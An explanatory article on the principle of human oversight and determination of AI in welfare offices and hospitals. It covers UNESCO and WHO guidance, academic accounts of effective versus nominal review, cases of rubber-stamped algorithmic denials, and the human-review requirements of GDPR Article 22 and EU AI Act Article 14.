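# Human oversight and determination of AI in public services and health systems

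## What is the principle of human oversight and determination?

Human oversight and determination is the principle that people, not AI systems, keep responsibility for decisions and the power to make, change or refuse them. The name comes from a recommendation on AI ethics adopted in November 2021 by the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Five months earlier, the World Health Organization (WHO) had published a very similar principle for medicine. Neither text is legally binding, but both describe what a hospital or welfare office owes people when it uses software in decisions about them.

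Software in a welfare office might compare a housing benefit claimant's declared income with payroll records, find two employers in the same month and flag a probable overpayment, when the claimant had simply changed jobs mid-month. The flag may go to a caseworker, who sees the two dates and closes the matter, or the software may stop the payment by itself and send a letter. Under the principle, managers have to decide whether a flag alone may stop a payment, and answer for that choice. The caseworker must understand the flag well enough to disagree with it, and have the authority to act on the disagreement. The claimant needs someone to write to who can correct the mistake. Someone outside the office, such as an auditor or a regulator, must be able to examine how the software treats claimants as a group.

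### What UNESCO's member states agreed

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the agreed wording of the principle in paragraphs 35 and 36, and several of its other provisions depend on the principle. It is the published edition of the text that UNESCO's General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021. Member states apply it voluntarily.

Under the first part of paragraph 35, states should make sure that ethical and legal responsibility for every stage in the life of an AI system, and for any remedy when something goes wrong, can be attributed to a physical person or an existing legal entity, such as a company or a ministry. The word "existing" matters because paragraph 68 advises states against giving AI systems legal personality, so a system cannot be held responsible for its own errors. The welfare office therefore cannot avoid responsibility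 by telling the claimant that the computer made the mistake. However, the clause establishes only that someone must be responsible. Paragraph 42 ties liability to each party's role but does not specify how a court should divide it between, say, the agency and its software supplier.

UNESCO derives a broad notion of oversight from this responsibility, one that includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. Under paragraph 62, states that acquire AI for sensitive uses, including welfare and health care, should have data protection authorities, sector regulators or other public bodies monitor the social and economic effects. Such checks on a whole system by regulators, auditors, courts and parliaments can be called institutional oversight. They catch patterns that a caseworker who sees one file at a time cannot notice, such as software that flags job changers far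 more often than other people.

Paragraph 36 allows people to rely on AI because it works well, and to cede control to it "in limited contexts", so a person need not make each decision. People still decide whether to cede control, and they keep ultimate responsibility. UNESCO does not define a limited context, but paragraph 57 asks public authorities to assess first whether adopting AI is appropriate, and to prohibit uses that would violate their human rights obligations. On this reading, the welfare office may let software stop payments, provided accountable people made that choice openly and can reverse it.

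Paragraph 36 ends by stating that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. Paragraph 26, under the separate principle of proportionality, has no such qualifier. It calls for "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death, and also where its effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse.

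The wording is stricter still for health care. In paragraph 123, UNESCO asks states that regulate AI for prediction, detection and treatment to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI can assist them. For example, a program may mark a shadow on a scan, but a person has to make the diagnosis. Read literally, this rules out autonomous diagnosis even of a trivial complaint, which paragraph 36 on its own would allow. UNESCO does not reconcile the two paragraphs. Its closest guidance is paragraph 11, under which governments should settle tensions between principles by considering the context and keeping measures proportionate.

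The provision most directly useful to the housing claimant is in paragraph 38, under another heading, transparency. People should know when an algorithm informed a decision about them. They should also be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to make their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision.

### Two ideas under one name

UNESCO names the principle "human oversight and determination" but does not define the two terms separately. The paragraphs under that heading use the word "oversight" but never "determination". Oversight is best understood as people's ability to monitor an AI system, understand it well enough to judge it, and intervene in time. Determination concerns authority, and requires that people decide what to leave to AI and remain responsible for the outcome.

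An organisation can have oversight without determination. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort referrals by urgency, and an update from the supplier lets the software close any referral it rates as trivial. Nurses watch the list all day, understand the ratings and reopen any referral the software closes by mistake. Their oversight is competent. But determination is missing, because nobody at the hospital decided to let the software close referrals and, if a patient comes to harm, the hospital and the supplier will each blame the other.

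Suppose a minister signs an order that software alone will decide applications for a winter heating grant, and accepts responsibility for it in parliament. The ministry assigns nobody to monitor the results, and the wrongful refusals come to light in spring. In this case, people determined what the software would do but did not oversee it.

### The WHO's version: protecting autonomy

WHO consulted 20 experts for its June 2021 guidance, which ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, republished. The first of the guidance's six principles is to protect autonomy. Letting machines do more by themselves must not undermine human autonomy, which in medicine means that people should stay in "full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The amount of oversight may depend on a system's risks, but it should always be meaningful. The experts suggest that a hospital could decide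 case by case whether to use AI, vary how much discretion staff keep, or prefer tools that rank several options over tools that give a single answer. These measures are meant to let clinicians override the system and let the hospital take back whatever it has delegated.

The WHO principle also covers the patient's autonomy, which UNESCO's paragraphs 35 and 36 do not. Under the WHO principle, informed consent should extend to the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans, and patients who withhold consent should not lose access to essential services. A hospital that told patients nothing about the software could still meet UNESCO's requirement that a human take the final decision, but it would fall short of the WHO principle.

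The experts do not treat "full control" as absolute. Leaving a task to people when a machine does it faster and more accurately can mean avoidable illness and death. The experts write that using a system "may be entirely justified" where there is compelling clinical evidence that it outperforms a human at a specific, well-defined decision. This is consistent with full control only if the term means control over what to delegate, which brings WHO close to UNESCO's paragraph 36. The experts set a firmer limit for rationing and triage, where they want AI to remain an aid, humans to make the critical life-and-death decisions, and the people affected to have a right to contest them.

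WHO goes further than UNESCO on who should answer for a mistake. In one of its cases, an AI system recommends a drug and dose by a method that the physician cannot follow. The system adds little if the physician disregards the recommendation, but accepting it may weaken the physician's authority and accountability. The guidance that ITU republished gives reasons not to put all the blame on the clinician, who does not control the algorithm, may be unable to understand it and may be using it only because the hospital chose it. Developers could otherwise scapegoat the user. Exempting clinicians completely would also be a mistake, since it would encourage them to rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. If a government agency or institution selected and validated a tool for a whole health system, accountability may rest with that body.

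The experts propose a "human warranty" to make such responsibility workable. Professionals, patients and designers agree on the critical points at which people should supervise an algorithm, both during development and in use, and a regulator or other supervisory authority validates the result. The physician with the puzzling dose is then no longer the only safeguard, because others have already asked whether the system is medically effective and whether staff can question it.

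WHO kept the principle in its later guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers large multi-modal models, the kind of AI behind chatbots that take in text, images and other data and generate new content. WHO's experts found that the 2021 principles remained relevant. A short summary of them describes humans as "in control", where the original wording was "full control", but a summary's wording is weak evidence that WHO changed its position. The summary adds that people should understand the part AI plays in their care.

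The 2024 guidance changes the account of what can go wrong. These models produce false statements that look exactly like true ones, in a confident tone that many users accept without question. Clinicians who pass routine work to computers may also gradually lose the skill to do it. They may then be unable to tell when to overrule an algorithm, or lack the confidence to do so or to carry on when the network fails. WHO's remedies include training for health workers and "human oversight colleges", through which the public would help check that health services use the models appropriately. These colleges are similar to UNESCO's public oversight. The most recent addition, published by WHO (2026) in September, concerns the ethics review of AI-related health research, not who decides on a patient's care.

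### Earlier roots and the basic terms

The idea is older than either text. Engineers who run power stations and pipelines have long practised supervisory control, in which a process runs by itself while an operator watches and steps in when necessary. In AI policy, an important forerunner is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. The guidelines put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and described three ways to provide it: a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. These labels are still common, though writers use them loosely. The table defines them in the sense most useful for public services, along with three related terms.

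| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | No decision takes effect until a person acts on it. | Software proposes to refuse a disability claim, and the letter goes out only after a caseworker approves it. |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. | A pump adjusts a patient's insulin overnight while a nurse watches the readings and can stop it. |
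| Human in command | People control whether, where and for what purpose an organisation uses a system at all. | A hospital board withdraws a tool that predicts which patients will miss appointments. |
| Decision support | AI output informs a person whose job it is to decide. | A program ranks three antibiotics and the doctor prescribes one. |
| Override | A person decides to reject or change an AI output. | A caseworker clears a fraud flag after reading the payslips. |
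| Automation bias | People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. | A pharmacist dispenses the adult dose on the screen although the chart shows that the patient is a child. |

The three arrangements can exist side by side. In the housing example, the agency's managers are in command, and the caseworker may be in the loop for stopped payments and on the loop for routine renewals. The EU experts wrote that keeping a human in the loop, with intervention in every decision cycle, is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

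"Decision support" describes the software's intended use, which may differ from how people use it. A doctor who always prescribes the first antibiotic on the list has in effect let the program decide, regardless of what the hospital calls the arrangement. Automation bias is one reason this happens. Review is nominal when the person formally approves outputs but lacks the time, information, authority or motive to change them. Neither UNESCO nor WHO offers a test for distinguishing nominal from genuine review.

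### Is UNESCO's wording too weak?

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, followed the UNESCO negotiations and commented on successive drafts. *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) gives its assessment of the text that went forward for adoption. GPD welcomed much of the text, including its firmer grounding in human rights law. But it found the sentence on life and death decisions too weak, and that sentence was adopted unchanged. GPD thought the text should have made clear that human determination and oversight are necessary wherever AI decision-making may produce legal effects or have serious implications for human rights.

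Stopping someone's housing benefit has legal effects and may cost them their home, yet few officials would class it as a life-and-death decision. If paragraph 36 were the only rule, an agency could let software make that decision.

The Recommendation offers such a claimant more than that one sentence. If a stopped payment leads to an eviction, the effect is surely difficult to reverse, and paragraph 26 then calls for a human to decide. Paragraph 38 gives the claimant access to a member of staff who can correct the error, and paragraph 62 provides for outside monitoring of welfare systems. Other campaigners valued these protections more. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the text's language on the rights of people affected by AI systems, which the group found sorely missing from the European Commission's draft AI Act at the time. Still, a right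 to have a decision reviewed helps only claimants who know they can complain and have the means to do so, and the stopped payment has already harmed them by the time anyone reads their complaint.

Still, there is a reasonable case for flexible wording. UNESCO was writing for 193 member states with very different administrations, and GPD itself reports that many of them insisted during the talks on a purely voluntary instrument. A stricter clause might have lost some of their support. GPD's formula is also very broad. Awarding a benefit has legal effects just as refusing one does, so an office that renews thousands of pensions a month would need a person to determine every renewal. Either pensions would arrive late or staff would sign off renewals without properly reviewing them. As with the well-defined tasks that WHO says machines perform better, requiring a human decision can itself do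 harm.

On balance, the objection holds for decisions against people but is much weaker for decisions in their favour. A government could meet most of GPD's concern by requiring a person to decide before a refusal, suspension or debt takes effect, while letting software grant what is due, so that staff need not review every approval. UNESCO's wording allows such a rule but does not clearly recommend it, so whether the housing claimant has that protection depends on the binding law where they live.

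## What separates real oversight from a person merely being present?

A rule that a person must decide before a refusal takes effect protects claimants only if that person actually considers the case. An official who approves 300 stopped payments in a morning complies with the rule, as does one who opens each file and reads the payslips. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what separates the two. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and conclude that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

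### Four ways to fail while signing everything

Causal power means that the person can affect the outcome. Suppose a benefits officer disagrees with a fraud flag and clicks "reject", but a supervisor reviews rejections on Fridays and the payment run is on Wednesday. The claimant loses the money anyway. Sterz and colleagues call choices like this pseudo-options, and their examples include a stop button that does not work. A person whose only option is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still has causal power.

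An overseer has epistemic access when they know well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. For example, a nurse might approve a program's proposals to check stable patients every four hours instead of every hour. If the screen shows only the word "stable", the nurse cannot know that the program never received the afternoon's blood pressure readings.

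Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which takes attention as well as will. In the eleventh hour of a night shift, the nurse may know what a missing reading means and still sign off anyway. A rested officer can fail in the same way if the work is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. A fast response can still be self-controlled, and Sterz and colleagues include even hitting a stop button by reflex.

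The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their due weight. An officer with the power, the payslips and a clear head may still approve a doubtful flag because the manager who asks for careful checks also sets a target for recovered overpayments. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. They also think that having to explain decisions may make people more attentive, but that someone who has to file a report after every override, and doubts it will convince anyone, may let a wrong output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, says that designers cannot prevent ill will, but that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

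In all of these cases the file contains a valid signature, so an auditor who counts signatures would find nothing wrong.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On their account, someone who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a harm is not responsible for preventing it. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs, so their conditions are more useful for identifying ineffective review than for confirming that a review is adequate.

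### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) considers the whole arrangement of software, designers, users and institutions, not just the individual overseer. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it expressed the demand that humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Policymakers liked the phrase, but designers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

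The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would have to behave differently. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this condition. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The housing benefit software from the previous section has the same defect. The agency's reason for stopping a payment is undeclared income, but the software responds to two employers in one month, so it treats a claimant who changes jobs mid-month as if they had undeclared income.

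Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. If the supplier's engineers know that the software ignores dates but assume caseworkers will check them, while the caseworkers accept that they are answerable but believe the software compares dates, nobody meets both requirements. This leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, even though a caseworker signed every file.

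Neither condition requires a person to take each decision. People can exercise control from a distance and in advance, for example by keeping a system away from situations it handles badly. Planners do this when they give self-driving vehicles their own lanes. This fits UNESCO's view that people may cede control in limited contexts if they keep responsibility. In the terms used earlier, tracing is close to determination, while Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe the person overseeing the system.

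The account is weakest on whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this to the context, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. Software that faithfully carried out a minister's unlawful policy would therefore qualify. It would help a claimant to know who was answerable, but they would still lose the benefit. The same question arises in medicine. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to clinical decision support, applies both conditions, and its full title quotes the complaint that the AI "only shows me one road". A program that offers a single treatment cannot respond to a patient who would accept a slower recovery for fewer side effects, so the doctor has to take that preference into account.

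### Is an overseer a necessary link in each decision?

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the human's role causally. They call a person in the loop constitutive, like a gate, and a person on the loop corrective, like a switch. In the first case the software acts only if the person approves, and in the second it acts unless the person objects in time. The two arrangements are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role in them differs in kind.

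They then classify oversight as corrective. They hold that a person acting as an overseer is not a necessary link in the chain that produces decisions and can intervene without taking part in every decision. A clerk who must click "approve" on each case is a necessary link, but is not overseeing the process if they click without using judgement.

Ordinary clinical sign-off is a hard test for this claim. Suppose a radiologist must sign every AI-drafted scan report before it reaches the ward. Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate, however routine it becomes. Yet when the radiologist notices a bleed that the software missed and corrects the draft, most people would call that oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-authored, uses a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-generated report as its example of real-time oversight.

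Baum and Laux answer that one person can hold both roles. The radiologist's signature puts the report into effect, and the radiologist's check corrects it. Without the check, signed reports would still go out with their errors. This distinction is the most useful part of the taxonomy because it identifies rubber-stamping, in which a person signs without checking.

However, the requirement that an overseer stand outside the decision chain does not fit hospitals well. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A radiologist with enough time and training meets that definition, and can intervene in clinical sign-off by refusing to sign. Standing outside the decision chain is an additional requirement. The taxonomy shows that being necessary to a decision is not enough to make someone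 an overseer, but it does not rule out that a necessary person can be one.

The gate is also useful in itself because it determines what happens when nobody reviews a case. If the caseworker is off sick, housing benefit continues under a gate, but a switch lets the software stop it. In a hospital, the reverse may be safer, since an urgent report that waits for a signature can delay treatment. Baum and Laux make a stronger point when they warn that people who run a process are less able to judge it critically, which is a reason to have someone else review the overall pattern of decisions.

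### How review becomes nominal

Heavy caseloads are the most obvious reason a reviewer can be present without providing real oversight. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at the health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files. Over two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. PXDX matched claims against a list and needed no advanced AI, but people reviewing an AI system's decisions face the same problem. A later ProPublica story, republished by the doctors' campaign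 group PNHP, reported that more careful reviews had time limits too. Cigna dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, and medical directors protested that they could not do a good job in that time.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, provided that reviewers or their organisations answer for errors, their capacity grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more material. Handing the excess to another AI system brings back the risk of error that the review was meant to contain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this "oversight saturation", in which repeated approval requests wear down reviewers' scrutiny until they approve by reflex, and may then disengage altogether. This can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

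Oversight also suffers when reviewers aren't given the reasons for a decision. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as a patient's gender. Explanations from the software may not fix this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. The housing caseworker needs the payslips, which can show that the software is wrong, more than an explanation of its score.

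In some organisations, staff risk being penalised if they disagree with an algorithm. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients would need nursing home care. The health news outlet STAT reported that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees had to follow the projections closely or risk dismissal, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series. Patients' lawyers allege in the amended complaint in *Lokken* (2024) that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated from the projections. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict for coverage decisions and that the lawsuit has no merit.

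The pressure to agree can be much milder than the threat of dismissal. The UK Home Office uses software called IPIC to recommend action in immigration cases, including deportations. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the data protection regulator, the ICO, that it sets no targets for acceptance and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Even if both accounts are accurate, an official with many cases left to finish has a reason to accept recommendations whatever their merits, because skipping the explanation saves time. Lawyers who supported Privacy International's complaint in August 2025 said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

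Oversight is harder to sustain when a system is nearly always right, because it is rational for people to direct their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad follows for some time, they fall into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues suggest that this weakens people's self-control or shifts their intentions away from what the job requires.

Skills also fade, as WHO's experts warned. Baum and Laux trace this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the work automation leaves to people is often the harder part. They add that a doctor who has spent years with an intensive care warning system may have learned to judge danger by the same signs the system uses. Such a doctor can still override an alert, but is less likely to notice the kind of patient the system misses.

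### What a reviewer adds: a worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, and later sections turn to measured catch rates. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 4% of them wrong, which makes 400 errors. A reviewer looks at every case, catches some of the errors and misses the rest. The reviewer also overturns some outputs that were correct, and so creates new errors. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

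final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If the reviewer catches 30% of errors (c) and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs (w), they miss 280 of the 400 errors and add 96 new ones among the 9,600 correct outputs. That leaves 376 errors, so reviewing 10,000 cases reduces the total by only 24. If c is 70% and w is still 1%, the reviewer misses 120 errors and adds 96, which leaves 216.

The reviewer breaks even when the errors caught equal the errors created, or ec = (1 − e)w. Solving for c gives w(1 − e)/e, or 0.01 × 0.96 ÷ 0.04, which is 24%. A reviewer who catches less than 24% of the software's errors leaves more errors in the results than the software would alone.

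Suppose the supplier improves the software until it errs in only 1% of cases, while the reviewer still spoils 1% of correct outputs. The break-even catch rate rises to 99%. Better software therefore requires the reviewer to catch a larger share of errors, while learned carelessness makes the reviewer less likely to do so. The solution is to lower w, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If w falls to 0.1%, the break-even catch rate falls to about 10%.

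The number of overrides is a poor measure of a review's quality, because overrides can do harm. Green reports that in experiments people's overrides of algorithms were typically wrong, and that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. The reviewer with a 30% catch rate overrides 216 outputs, of which 120 were wrong. Someone who overrode 216 outputs at random would be expected to correct only about nine errors and, by overturning correct outputs, to raise the total number of errors from 400 to 599. Some of the official guidance that Green surveyed treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign of rubber-stamping, so an agency could satisfy it by overriding at random.

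The table adds staff time, on the assumption that a 20-second look catches 30% of errors and a ten-minute review catches 70%, though more time does not guarantee a better review.

| Review of 10,000 cases | Staff hours | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 20 seconds a case | 56 | 120 | 96 | 376 |
| 10 minutes a case | 1,667 | 280 | 96 | 216 |

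The longer review takes 30 times as many hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. It removes 160 more errors, which works out to about ten extra hours per error. Ten hours is a short time to spend preventing a family from losing its home, but a long time to spend preventing a reminder letter from going to the wrong address. The formula treats all errors alike, so an agency has to judge separately whether the extra time is justified. The agency can also save time by reviewing fewer cases. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are refusals and staff check only those, for ten minutes each, the review takes 167 hours.

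### Who takes the blame

When a nominal review lets a harmful error through, the reviewer's name is on the file. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

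One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's own emergency braking.

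Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. The Three Mile Island crew made the accident worse, and the safety driver was looking down. Blame also does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known of the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the public heard. Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens and suggest when to expect it, but a few famous accidents cannot show how common it is in hospitals or welfare offices.

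Sterz and colleagues' conditions explain why such blame is unfair. A caseworker who cannot see the payslips, or whose rejection has no effect, lacks what moral responsibility requires, and the same lack makes the review useless. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Requiring a signature may therefore not make reviewers as careful as an agency expects.

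Green adds that requiring human oversight can serve the interests of an agency's leaders, who can advertise an algorithm as more accurate than their staff and then, when something goes wrong, blame the staff who were supposed to check it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology had not failed. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the leaders who chose the tool were more responsible than the detectives who used it, and that policymakers should stop relying on individual reviewers as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues think policymakers should not give up on reviewers until someone has made clear what effective oversight requires. The worked example supports a position between the two, because the same reviewer can do a lot of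 good or net harm, depending on numbers that an agency could measure.

Few organisations that advertise a "human in the loop" say what the human achieves. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this with greenwashing, in which companies use environmental language to make their products look better than they are. The paper also objects to the loop metaphor. In a robot's control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machine, but a decision about a benefit or a scan does not normally return to its source in that way. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. It is convenient for suppliers that the phrase can mean either controlling a system or only being told about it.

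Baum and Laux would redefine the existing terms rather than abandon them, and their definitions help an engineer decide whether the software should wait for approval. The definitions are less useful to a patient, because a person who clicks without reading still counts as in the loop. Wilson and colleagues ask questions that are more useful to the patient, namely whether the human takes part in training the system or in its actual decisions, what effect the human has on those decisions, and whether there is any evidence of that effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the problem "fictional human oversight" and would similarly replace claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of the reviewer's power. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often the supposed human in the loop has no real effect. They propose to study this by surveying and observing these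 people, including how often they override the AI and how often they simply go along with it.

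## What does the law require of the human?

In several legal systems, the legal consequences of an automated decision now depend on whether a person really took part in it, and each system has its own test. One example shows how the tests differ. Software reads the medical reports on file for a person receiving a disability benefit, estimates the chance that they no longer qualify, and recommends that the welfare office stop the benefit. An officer approves the recommendation, and the payments end.

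### The GDPR: did the software in effect decide?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a disability benefit clearly has legal effects. But the welfare office could argue that Article 22 does not apply, because the officer made the decision and the software only gave advice.

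The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

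The Court said Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank would almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score was too low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is already a decision under Article 22.

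A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not have explained it because banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

The ruling may well cover the disability case. If officers stop the benefit almost every time the software recommends it, the recommendation plays the same determining role as the credit score. But the Court tied its concern about circumvention to a situation with three parties. A welfare office that runs its own software holds the information the claimant needs, so this part of the Court's reasoning applies less strongly to it.

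The test also measures how much people depend on a score, not how carelessly they review it. A high rate of agreement, like a count of overrides, does not show whether officers read the files. Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities jointly adopted in 2018 requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so an officer who only glances at the score would not meet it.

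If Article 22 applies, stopping the benefit can still be lawful. The CJEU described the article as a prohibition in principle, which holds even if the claimant never invokes it, but there are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A welfare office would normally rely on the second. The safeguards must then include at least the claimant's right to obtain human intervention, put their case and challenge the decision, along with technical measures to minimise errors. Because the software uses health data, the office also needs either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

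Under Article 22, therefore, an officer can genuinely decide before the payments end, or the law may let software end them and give the claimant access to a person afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. This proposal is in a separate bill from the AI amendments described below.

### The EU AI Act: could the officer have stopped it?

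The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the conditions in which people oversee them. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, according to Baum and Laux, who call this role a gate. They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a structurally different kind of involvement, from someone who can monitor and correct the system.

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, including the disability software. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the main duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It may build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system,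 in this case the welfare office.

The provider must enable the officer to do five things. The first is to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the provider trained the software mainly on files about physical injuries, the officer needs to know that before relying on a score for someone with bipolar disorder. The officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance that the claimant no longer qualifies, or only that the file ranks above 80% of the others.

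The officer must be able to decide, in any particular case, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Someone must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, through a "stop" button or something similar. For benefit software, that could mean suspending all pending recommendations after an update goes wrong. An officer has only part of what Article 14 describes if they can reject one file but cannot report that the software is misreading a whole group of files.

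The remaining ability is to stay aware of automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the one the disability officer uses. But the duty is only to enable awareness. A provider could plausibly meet it with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual, and an officer who knows about automation bias can still fall into it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. This matters because many of the causes are outside the provider's control. For example, the welfare office sets the caseload and any target for savings.

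Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 gives disability claimants no equivalent protection. It would allow the software to stop the benefit on its own while an officer monitored it, and the claimant would have to look to the GDPR or national law for a right to a human decision.

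### What the welfare office has to provide

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the welfare office, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). An officer whose rejections a supervisor routinely reverses without reading them would seem to lack the authority. A temporary worker who has never learned how the benefit rules treat fluctuating conditions lacks the competence.

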